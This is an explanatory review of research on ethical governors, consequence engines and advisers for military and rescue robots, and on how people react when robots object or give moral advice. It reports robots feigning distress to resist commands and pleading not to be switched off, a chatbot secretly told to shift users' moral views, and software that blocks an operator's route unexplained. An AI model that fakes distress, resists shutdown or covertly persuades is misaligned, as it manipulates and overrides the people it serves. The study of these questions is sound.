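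- The screen lists each prohibition that the attack would break, with the reasoning and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can read on down to the relevant law.
- The operator acknowledges each violation separately.
- A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, also has to approve the override.
- The software records the override and notifies higher authorities and lawyers, both in the US military and internationally.

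If the operator is firing the weapon directly, the recommended design is a "two-trigger" pull. The first pull displays a warning if firing would break a prohibition or if there is no obligation to fire, and only the second pull fires the weapon.

The procedure is meant to make clear who is responsible. Arkin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war but must then bear the guilt. They want only people to make that decision. Once people override the governor, the robot counts as an extension of them, and they can't blame it. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the message to military lawyers would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks.

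The team also suggests that it may be wiser to leave out the override, so that the governor can err only by not firing. That would prevent some atrocities, but a robot that wrongly holds its fire may fail to protect soldiers under attack.

The table also creates a hidden danger, because an override reverses whatever the governor has set. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack and leaves the override on. If civilians then walk into the area, the governor switches to "do not fire", the override reverses that too, and the robot can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it again every time the governor's setting changed. Separate controls for stopping and allowing an attack would be safer.

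Arkin's team built only part of the advisor. To test it, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and checked that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared for two missions, one of them the funeral. The test showed that the software can find the right text, but didn't measure whether a soldier would read it, or keep reading it after ticking the same boxes before fifty missions.

### A robot that simulates its next move

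*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, describes a robot that predicts the consequences of its own actions and of the movements of people and other robots, and sometimes puts itself at risk to prevent harm. A component called the consequence engine simulates each action the robot could take next, and the software then rules out those with bad results.

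*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) illustrates the idea with the example of a person walking towards a hole. Each of the robot's four possible actions gets a danger score from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).

| Robot's action | Predicted result | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | Person falls into the hole | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | Both fall into the hole | 10 | 10 |
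| Ahead and right | Robot bumps into the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | Person falls into the hole | 0 | 10 |

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) have the robot take one of the actions that are safe by default if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it takes the action that puts the person in the least danger. In this example, the danger scores for the person are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4, moving ahead and to the right, and causes a slow collision. A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stand still.

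Adding the two scores would give the same answer in this case, since the collision totals 8 and the next best action totals 10. But if the collision scored 6 for both the person and the robot, its total would be 12, and a robot that added the scores would let the person fall. Under the published rule, the robot would still cause the collision, because 6 is less than 10. The real robots did use a weighted sum, but the team chose weights that put the person's safety first.

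According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the engine ran its simulations on a laptop that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. It simulated about 30 actions every half second, each covering about 70 cm of movement. This range was enough for small, slow laboratory robots, but a person walking at normal speed covers 70 cm in about half a second.

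Other small robots stood in for people in the experiments. With one "person" heading for the hole, the robot prevented the fall every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%, so it saved neither in roughly 42%. In a balanced dilemma, the robot wavered between the two because it made each choice with no memory of the last. Winfield and colleagues consider sticking to the first choice regardless to be just as bad.

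Deciding whom to save when two people are in danger is also a moral question, which better engineering can't answer. The version by Dennis and colleagues adds up the harm to everyone, so it favours saving the larger number. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, points out that on a rival view everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, whatever the size of their group. A designer has to choose between these views, and may do so by default without noticing.

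Dennis and colleagues also tried to prove that the robot would behave as intended. They rebuilt the experiment on a grid of 25 squares and used a program to check every possible sequence of moves. The check showed that whenever a person was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that person didn't fall into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof covers the robot's choices in a simplified grid where people either stayed put or moved towards the hole, so it can't show that the engine would predict real people correctly.

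In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) calls the robot "minimally ethical", but not ethical in a sense that an ethicist might accept.

### From blocking an action to giving advice

The Bristol robot protected people by getting in their way, whereas a later robot advised them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) imagine someone playing a shell game, guessing which cup hides a ball, with help from a robot that can see through the cups. In the laboratory, two positions on the floor represented the cups, and only the robot had the information about which was correct.

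The robot uses the person's direction of travel to work out which position they are heading for. It then simulates five options: doing nothing, walking to the left or right position, or pointing to the left or right position. For each option, it predicts where it and the person will end up and how good that outcome is for the person. The robot did nothing unless the person was heading for the wrong position, in which case it waved its arms and pointed to the correct one, and the person changed course. Vanderelst and Winfield warn that the same design can be used for bad purposes.

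The "person" was a second robot, and the simulation assumed that people always go where the robot points. This makes pointing look as effective as standing in the way. Airline pilots promptly and fully followed their collision warnings only about half the time. If people heeded the shell-game robot at that rate, pointing would prevent only half of their mistakes. Standing in the way might prevent more, but it would take away their choice. To compare the two options, the robot would need a realistic estimate of how often people accept its advice. Later experiments with human participants have begun to measure this.

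### Ethical advice for a busy operator

*Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) describes a system that advises people who supervise swarms of small drones in emergencies. The operator makes every decision, whereas Arkin's governor acts unless people override it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, acts as three advisers: a Safety Controller, an Ethical Governor and a Regulatory Auditor. Each draws on its own standards, which for the Ethical Governor include European data protection law and Red Cross codes of conduct.

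The advisers give no advice until something changes. In one example, the wind reaches 22 mph and the forecast is worsening. The software prompts the model to choose the relevant advisers, and the model selects only the Safety Controller, whose advice is to fly lower and slower. The model then shortens the advice to two sentences for the operator.

Other cases involve several advisers. When a drone has five minutes of battery left and must land on a neighbour's lawn, the Safety Controller recommends landing quickly and safely, the Ethical Governor warns against filming private property, and the Regulatory Auditor warns against entering it. In another scenario, the Ethical Governor recommends turning off the cameras to protect privacy, but the Regulatory Auditor recommends recording to document compliance.

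Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see this disagreement as useful because the operator learns that two legitimate concerns conflict. That is better than software that picks one without telling the operator. But the sample advice consists mostly of instructions, and the operator would also need to know what each choice would lead to, such as whose garden the drone would film or what evidence would be lost. A two-sentence summary could easily leave out the conflict.

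The tests used three simulated scenarios suggested by two drone researchers. No operators took part, and Hernandez and Cleland-Huang acknowledge that they can't yet claim the advice is useful to operators.

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), a report for Australia's defence department, examines what could go wrong when one operator controls many military vehicles. It focuses on Allied IMPACT (AIM), which Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States built around the IMPACT planner. In a 2018 exercise, one operator managed 17 vehicles, which would normally take about 68 people.

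AIM's Authority Pathway leads the operator through nine steps before a weapon can fire. One step requires authorisation from command, so a person judges whether the attack is lawful. But operators in the exercise said it was sometimes unclear which of several engagements the tool referred to. An operator could therefore carefully complete every check for one target while approving an attack on another. This would be a failure of Level 1 SA, and better moral reasoning in the software wouldn't prevent it.

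The researchers also wrote fictional scenarios to explore the risks. In one, an operator wants to send a drone on an urgent mission by a direct route that briefly crosses civilian airspace. Air traffic control has no objection, but the software blocks the route without explanation. The operator takes the longer route, and the drone arrives after the mission has ended. Arkin's advisor would at least have shown which rule applied and let the operator and a superior overrule it.

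In another scenario, a ground robot finds toys and children's books in a building, and the software classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers nearby suspect they are enemy fighters. The software gives no confidence rating, so the commander assumes the classification is reliable and uses tear gas. The occupants turn out to be fighters, who attack and cause casualties. If the screen had read "toys found, nobody seen", the commander could have weighed that against the soldiers' reports. Tear gas might still have been the right choice on that evidence, since children could have been inside.

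Gaetjens and colleagues also ask how an operator can tell which policies the software includes. If the software raises no objection, either the action violates no policy or nobody has programmed the relevant one, and the screen looks the same in both cases. A list of the policies the software checked would help, though an operator with 17 vehicles might have little time to read it.

Operators have tried only one of these designs, AIM. The exercise tested whether one person could manage the vehicles, not whether the software prevented unlawful attacks.

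### Can software tell who is a combatant?

The governor's prohibitions protect civilians only if the robot recognises them as civilians. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately, but acknowledged that the technology of the time could not do so in most situations. Dennis and Fisher note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that the test scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The tests therefore checked whether the software applied its rules correctly to facts it already had.

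The governor handles known uncertainty sensibly, because it stops the robot from firing at targets the robot can't identify. The danger is that the robot may confidently mistake a civilian for a fighter. An attack on that civilian can then pass every check, just as an automated car can plan a path through a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

Even accurate software can mistake many civilians for combatants. Suppose 100 of a town's 2,000 people are combatants and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will label 95 combatants and 95 of the 1,900 civilians as combatants, so half the people with that label will be civilians. Better sensors would reduce the errors, but a person's legal status also depends on things that are hard to see, such as whether someone with a rifle is fighting, guarding a shop or trying to surrender.

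Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the law sets no ratio between them. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon could simulate many scenarios, work out for itself how much weight to give proportionality and the protection of its own side's forces, and then decide whether to fire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues instead that software may inform these judgements but the commander and legal officer must make them. The second position is more convincing, because a simulation might predict how many soldiers and civilians would die under each option, but it can't determine how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to save a soldier.

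### Harms that a simulation leaves out

A consequence engine may also predict the wrong things. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that judging actions by their consequences suits robots because a simulation can estimate them. But Dennis and Fisher point out that a simulation can predict some harms, such as a collision, but not others, such as a loss of personal freedom. Their example is a robot that helps someone who smokes at home. If the robot scored only physical danger, it would object to every cigarette. They suggest that it should make sure the person knows the risks and then leave them alone.

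The way a screen presents a correct prediction can still mislead operators. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, argues that deciding what an interface shows is a moral choice because it affects what operators can notice and care about. In a disaster, for example, a display might highlight survivors' body heat and show everything uncertain in a single colour. Rescuers would then tend to go where the sensors work well, and might neglect people under thick rubble. Longo recommends showing conflicting data and the limits of the model's confidence. The IMPACT experiments offer some support, since students made their best decisions when they could see the uncertainty, though they also took longer.

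The choice also affects who gets the blame. Arkin's team thinks that having operators accept each obligation and sign their names solves the problem of who is responsible for a robot's actions. Longo warns that the operator can become a "moral crumple zone", the person who absorbs the blame for failures across a whole system. A signature proves that someone accepted responsibility, but not that they had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. Longo therefore wants the records to include the reasons available to the operator at the time, as well as the outcome. Without those reasons, if an AIM operator confused two targets, the nine completed steps would look like deliberate approval.

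## A robot that protests against a command

Arkin's ethical governor and the designs that followed it were mostly not tested on operators, so they reveal little about how people react when a machine objects. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz studied this at Tufts University with a robot that did no moral reasoning. An experimenter in another room controlled it and had it protest on cue. Briggs and Scheutz (2014) report in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* that the protest made most people hesitate and some give up. However, the robot protested by showing distress and told people almost nothing about consequences.

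### The red tower

Each student participant gave spoken orders to a small humanoid robot called a Nao. The instructions were to have it knock down at least one of three towers of drinks cans, and preferably more. Before the task began, the robot placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and told the participant that it was very proud of its work.

For half the participants, the robot then obeyed every order. For the others, it resisted orders to knock down the red tower.

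| Order | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| First | "Look, I just built the red tower!" |
| Second | "But I worked really hard on it!" |
| Third | "Please, no!" It kneels, lowers its head into its hand and sobs |
| Fourth | It walks slowly to the tower with its head down, knocks it over and sobs again |

Participants could therefore always get their way by repeating themselves. With the ethical governor, they would have needed a second person's approval.

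All 10 people with the obedient robot knocked down the red tower, compared with 6 of the 10 whose robot protested. Eight of those 10 switched to another tower at some point after the robot objected, and the other two had left the red tower until last. Some tried to bargain with the robot, although their instructions listed only four commands it would understand. One told it to knock down the tower and then rebuild it.

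### How strong is six out of ten?

Briggs and Scheutz used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. Four of the 20 participants spared the tower. If the protest made no difference, any four of the 20 were equally likely to be the ones who did, and there are 4,845 ways to pick four people from 20. In 210 of these, all four belong to the protest group. The probability of a result this favourable to the protest is therefore

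210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043,

which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. This is a one-sided test, because it counts only results in which the protest discourages people. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, with all four in the obedient group, and gives about 0.087.

In their first report of the experiment, *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012), Briggs and Scheutz justify the one-sided test by saying that a protest would, if anything, make people more hesitant. That is reasonable, but a protest could also irritate people into insisting, and in the later experiments those who knocked down the tower did find the robot more annoying. A two-sided test seems safer, and by that test the first experiment is only suggestive. Even the one-sided result depends on a single person, since the probability would have been 0.105 if seven people had knocked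 down the tower instead of six.

The evidence that the protest made people uncomfortable is much stronger. On a scale from 1 to 9, comfort with ordering the red tower's destruction averaged 5.0 with the protest and 8.5 without it (p = 0.0001). However, people who went ahead were not reliably more comfortable than people who stopped, so this experiment doesn't show that discomfort changed participants' minds.

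### More towers

Briggs and Scheutz ran two further experiments, both without an obedient robot for comparison. In one, 8 of 13 people left the red tower standing, though one of the eight had never ordered its destruction. (The 2014 article's discussion implies seven, but its average ratings are only possible with groups of eight and five.) In the other, a second Nao watched the first build the tower, then took the orders and protested on the builder's behalf. Seven of 14 people spared the tower, so the protest seemed to work about as well when the robot defended another robot's work.

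Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, replaced the second Nao with a wheeled robot for about half their participants. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, returned to the single Nao and had it protest either aloud or in text on a laptop, where a sad-face symbol replaced the sobbing.

| Experiment | Robot taking the orders | Left the red tower standing |
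|---|---|---|
| First | Builder, obedient | 0 of 10 |
| First | Builder, protesting | 4 of 10 |
| Second | Builder, protesting | 8 of 13 |
| Third | Second humanoid, protesting | 7 of 14 |
| Appearance | Second humanoid, protesting | 4 of 13 |
| Appearance | Wheeled robot, protesting | 3 of 14 |
| Speech or text | Builder, protesting aloud | 8 of 21 |
| Speech or text | Builder, protesting in text | 11 of 21 |

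Altogether, 45 of the 106 people who could have met a protest left the tower standing, compared with none of the 10 who had an obedient robot. The two-sided p-value for this difference is about 0.006. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment alone, but the same 10 people are the comparison group for everyone, and most of the 106 took part in separate experiments. With only 10 people, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter, and the rate in the appearance experiment was hardly higher, with 7 of 27 people sparing the tower.

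A humanoid appearance made no significant difference (p = 0.45). Briggs and colleagues find this encouraging, since a military or medical robot may need to look nothing like a person. But the groups had only 13 and 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect.

There was also no reliable difference between speech and text. Briggs and colleagues think speech is probably slightly more persuasive, but their counts suggest the opposite.

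People's beliefs about the robot's purpose may have mattered more than its appearance or speech. In the appearance experiment, participants rated from 1 to 9 whether the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower. Those who had it knock the tower down averaged 7.7, and those who refrained averaged 3.9. They answered afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. One person who refrained wasn't emotionally moved, but had concluded that the robot would never obey.

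### Pleading to stay switched on

A larger experiment includes the control group that most of the tower studies lack. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018), 85 people planned a week and played a question game with a Nao robot, then were told they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of 43 people left it on when it begged, compared with 1 of 42 when it said nothing. Those who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 5 seconds without one.

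The experimenters had made switching off optional, so people who left the robot on weren't disobeying anyone. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 people beforehand to switch the robot off when they finished. The robot then asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark, and 35 left it on. People who felt more tension about the request were more likely to go along with it. Őrsi and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues in which everyone switched the robot off despite its pleas, though they hesitated almost three times as long if it had seemed intelligent and agreeable.

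These results are good evidence that a plea can change what some people do. They are also a little alarming, because about a third of Őrsi's participants put a machine's simulated fear ahead of a clear human instruction. If the machine had been faulty, leaving it on could have been dangerous.

### How blunt should a refusal be?

A robot can object without crying, but its designers still have to choose its words. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* that the bluntness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the wrong. They draw on politeness theory, in which "face" means the public self-image that people try to protect. A refusal on moral grounds threatens the other person's face by implying that they wanted something bad. The researchers expected people to accept a large threat to face when the wrong was serious, but to resent it when the wrong was minor.

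The study's 58 online participants watched videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. The robot either responds with a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or rebukes the student by calling the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

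| Request | Question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | About right | Much too harsh |
| Look in the wallet | Probably not harsh enough | About right |

Only the top right cell, "too harsh", has overwhelming evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The factor for that cell was about 89,000, while the other three had factors between 1.4 and 3, which is weak evidence. The rebuke over the hint was also the only response that clearly made the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure to choose the milder wording. This advice need not conflict with the earlier finding that critical comments from a planning agent raised operators' trust, because criticizing a plan is less personal than accusing someone of wrongdoing.

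Neither response changed how wrong participants thought the request was, or how acceptable it would be for the robot to comply. In the rebuke, the robot said that looking in the wallet was wrong, which participants already believed. The experiment can't show whether a rebuke would have stopped the student, because participants only watched.

A larger study gives the matching rule less support. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people videos of a robot refusing four requests, which ranged from tampering with a teammate's payment code to a playful prank. The robot refused in four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

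| Style | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Formal, citing rules or apologising | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Informal and friendly | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Hinting | 4.1 | 5.1 |

The best style of refusal did not change with the request, as it should have if matching style to request were important. On whether the refusal fitted the offence, the evidence against such a pattern was about 22 to 1. Mott and colleagues still recommend some matching, with the blunt style for material harm and the formal one for social offences, and suggest that their four requests may not have differed enough to show its value. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 31 students, had found such a pattern for effectiveness and appropriateness. Until someone tests a wider range of wrongs, a direct and formal refusal looks like a sensible default.

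Direct replies also help the operator tell whether the robot has refused a command, and so anticipate what it will do next. One participant asked of the vaguer replies, "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?"

### Pressure and information

An objection can dissuade an operator by making the order unpleasant to give or by showing its consequences. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, gives the example of a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. The robot could reply that it is worried and somebody could get hurt, or that it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly. A projected-outcome display might add that the crate is 8 kg over the limit and would probably fall on the person below (these details are invented).

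The supervisor can check the weight, move the person or point out that the crate is empty, but has no similar way to check the worry. This difference matters most when the robot is mistaken, because a supervisor who gives in to worry will do so whether or not the crate is too heavy.

The tower robot gave almost no information of this kind. Participants had just watched it build the tower, so they already knew what they would be destroying. The only new consequence was that the robot would sob. The pleas to stay switched on were an even clearer case of protest without such information, since they concerned only the robot's supposed welfare.

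Briggs and colleagues suspect that the reasons in the protest mattered more than the emotion. When the robot protested in text, 10 of the 11 people who spared the tower said they did so because of the robot's reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture. But "Please, no" also expresses reluctance, and it gives no reason. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that to separate the effects of reasons and emotion, they would have needed one robot that refused without a reason and another that gave its reason without distress.

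Testing an unjustified protest would be equally important, because without one the experiments can't separate hits (accepting correct advice) from misuse (accepting wrong advice). It isn't clear that sparing the tower was right, since the participants' job was to test the robot by knocking things down. The stakes were also tiny. Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many people would have left the tower standing if offered a good sum to topple all three.

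### Is feigned distress manipulation?

Briggs and Scheutz suggested that a protest might stop operators from overriding an ethical system flippantly. This is the strongest argument for feigned distress. An operator who has dismissed many warnings may ignore the next one, but would probably notice a sobbing robot. If the sobbing prevented an unlawful attack, the brief deception might seem acceptable.

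The objection to a protesting robot is that the operator would be responding to suffering that doesn't exist. One participant in the first experiment joked about being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. The protest can also mislead people about the robot's abilities. Participants rated the protesting robot's comprehension at 7.9 out of 9 and the obedient one's at 4.1, although an experimenter controlled both. An operator who overestimates what a robot understands may trust its next protest too much.

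Briggs and Scheutz themselves also warn that the display causes real distress in people, and that lonely people in particular may devote care to a machine that can't benefit from it. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, the researcher Wieringa likewise says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretends to be distressed. The same technique could be misused, for example to discourage customers from cancelling a service. Briggs and Scheutz don't rule out the technique, but ask designers to weigh the harm it might prevent against the harm it might do.

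On balance, feigned distress seems like a poor choice for most systems that advise operators. It helps only when the robot is right, but it puts about as much pressure on operators when the robot is wrong. The effect may also fade once operators learn that the sobbing is a recording, and they might then discount the robot's honest warnings too. In the second tower experiment, people who knocked down the tower were more inclined to believe, correctly, that somebody was controlling the robot remotely. This is only weak evidence that the protest works better on people who misunderstand the robot, because the third experiment did not replicate the result.

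A robot can appeal to an operator's emotions without feigning distress. A live picture of the families inside a building may upset an operator who is about to order an attack, but the families are real and the operator ought to know about them. The designers could still manipulate the operator by showing the picture only when they wanted the attack called off, or by leaving out the fighters in the next room.

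A machine can also object honestly and firmly while leaving the decision to its user. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine should be able to refuse an order, but that the chain of command should let its user override the objection. Its examples include a robot guide dog that won't go forward because it isn't safe, and an assistant that won't fetch a beer for an alcoholic. The guide dog's user can't see the danger and needs to be told about it. The drinker probably knows the risk already, so a tearful robot would only add pressure without telling them anything new.

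## Moral advice to military cadets and other decision-makers

The protesting robots put pressure on people but gave them almost no information about consequences. Other researchers have tested advisers that simply recommend a moral choice, and in one case people could also see the death toll of each option. People often follow such advice, even when it is random or comes without a reason.

### Soldiers or civilians

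*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets during a three-month course. The cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser who gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human adviser and 41 to a robot with a humanlike face.

At the end, the cadets considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. They saw approximate casualty figures for each of five options.

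| Option | Who dies | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Few soldiers, most civilians | 5 million |
| 5 | No soldiers, all the civilians | 4 million |

This is a simple projected-outcome display, and its figures look rounded. If "most" means three-quarters, the totals would be 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 million. A cadet who saw only the rounded figures would have thought that the same number of people would die under options 3 and 4, when half a million fewer would die under option 4.

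Each cadet chose three times, first without any advice. The adviser then sent a written message recommending the option with the fewest total deaths (option 5), and the cadet chose again. The same adviser then sent a second message recommending the option with the fewest civilian deaths (option 1), and the cadet made a final choice. The cadets had the casualty figures from the start, so the messages added only advice about which figure to minimise.

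### Where the cadets ended up

| | Human adviser | Robot adviser | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 10 of 21 | 20 of 41 | 30 of 62 |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 10 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 28 of 30 |

The robot and the person look about equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%, but the groups are so small that the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

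Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first advice, 16 finished with their original choice and 14 with a new one. *Robots in the moral loop* reports that, across all the cadets, 19 finished more protective of civilians than they had started and only one finished less so. At least 13 of the 14 must therefore have ended up closer to the second recommendation than they began, and hardly anyone kept to the first. Tossell and colleagues describe the 14 as having integrated the advice into a lasting change, but the direction of the changes suggests otherwise, and the researchers measured nothing after the third choice that could show whether any change lasted.

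They call the swing back a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after a machine has swayed them. It could equally be obedience, because a cadet who moves from option 1 to option 3 and back has returned to their own view but has also done what the adviser last recommended. Everyone received the two messages in the same order. Reversing the order for half the cadets would have helped to separate these explanations.

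The cadets' written explanations shifted along with their choices. The share mentioning reducing total deaths fell from 49% after the first message to 22% after the second, while the share mentioning protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. No more than 8% at either point said they were just following the adviser, which Tossell and colleagues take as evidence against unthinking obedience. Some cadets were openly sceptical, and one wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness". Another cadet, after three months with a human adviser, couldn't remember who the adviser was.

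### The missing control group

No group of cadets made the three choices without advice. Such a control group would have shown how many people change their minds just because they are asked again. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment that had a control group, whose members answered 18 moral dilemmas without influence from people or AI.

Second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain the cadets' behaviour, because the group moved towards option 5 after the first message and back towards option 1 after the second. All 34 cadets who changed their choice after the second message moved towards protecting civilians. A control group would therefore probably have changed the estimated size of the effect rather than eliminated it.

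Tossell and colleagues conclude that isolated recommendations are unlikely to change anyone's moral priorities for long. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

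When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings did not reliably change after the neutral chats. But the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the test would have been more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some high ratings higher.

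Unlike the cadets, these participants never heard the opposite case from the same adviser. Moral advice may last when nobody contradicts it.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Nobody could mark the cadets' choices right or wrong. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission with a correct answer. According to UC Merced's *Study*, the university's account of the work, participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They then played 12 rounds:

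1. Eight images flashed up for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies.
2. One image reappeared without its mark. The participant decided from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rated their confidence.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. The participant decided again, and then either fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot had said when introducing itself that it could make mistakes, and participants never learned whether they were right. The first experiment, with 135 people, compared a life-sized humanoid robot with a projection of it. The second, held online, paired each of 423 people with one of three virtual robots, the most basic of which gave its verdict in a text box.

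| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse right answers, so accuracy should have stayed above 45%. Even 45% is much worse than a person would have done by ignoring the robot.

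The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their identifications in 65% to 69% of disagreements, whichever robot they had.

Participants had some ability to tell good objections from bad ones. The rates in the first experiment imply that they accepted about 72% of the robot's correct objections and 53% of its wrong ones. But most of the objections were wrong, because most of the participants' first answers were right.

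Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. That seems a lot to ask, because someone who is only guessing will disagree with a perfect adviser half the time too, and participants' confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55%. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 out of 5). Deferring is sensible for anyone who believes that. Their mistake was to credit the robot with an ability it had never demonstrated.

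The researchers suggest, as one remedy, making people think before they see the advice. Yet these participants had already committed to an answer, with no time limit, before the robot responded. The airline pilots who wanted a computer to withhold its recommendation until they had decided might get less protection from this than they hope. The experiment doesn't show that deciding first is useless, because no group saw the advice straight away.

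The participants were students and members of the public, and the researchers stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. The task also tested memory more than moral judgement. The failure was in Level 1 situational awareness, which here meant knowing whether the picture had shown enemies or civilians, and the robot gave no evidence that could have helped.

### Advice with and without an argument

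In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether reasons make moral advice more persuasive. Their 1,269 online participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice for or against pushing, with or without a supporting argument. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from "a moral advisor". All the advice was based on answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, before it stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

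The table shows how many people thought it right to push.

| Adviser | Argument included? | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

Responses differed by 43 to 59 percentage points depending on which advice people read, while the argument made no reliable difference. This experiment also lacked a group without advice, so it can't show which recommendation moved people further from what they would otherwise have thought. The gap may be somewhat inflated because Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who could later identify the adviser and the advice, and people who had paid no attention to the advice were probably more likely to fail that check.

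People who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT, although the wording was identical, and rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower. Krügel and colleagues think these people followed the advice first and justified it afterwards by telling themselves that it made sense, since they couldn't appeal to a chatbot's authority. Alternatively, people may expect less of a chatbot and so find the same sentences more impressive. If Krügel and colleagues are right, the cadets' explanations are poor evidence of why they changed their minds.

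Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same with everyday problems. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find you could get $300 online. The researchers had 663 people answer on a 100-point scale before and after a chatbot recommended the selfish option. A recommendation without reasons, padded with a restatement of the problem, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. A recommendation with good reasons moved them perhaps 10 points, which was not reliably more. One with absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved them about 7 points away from it.

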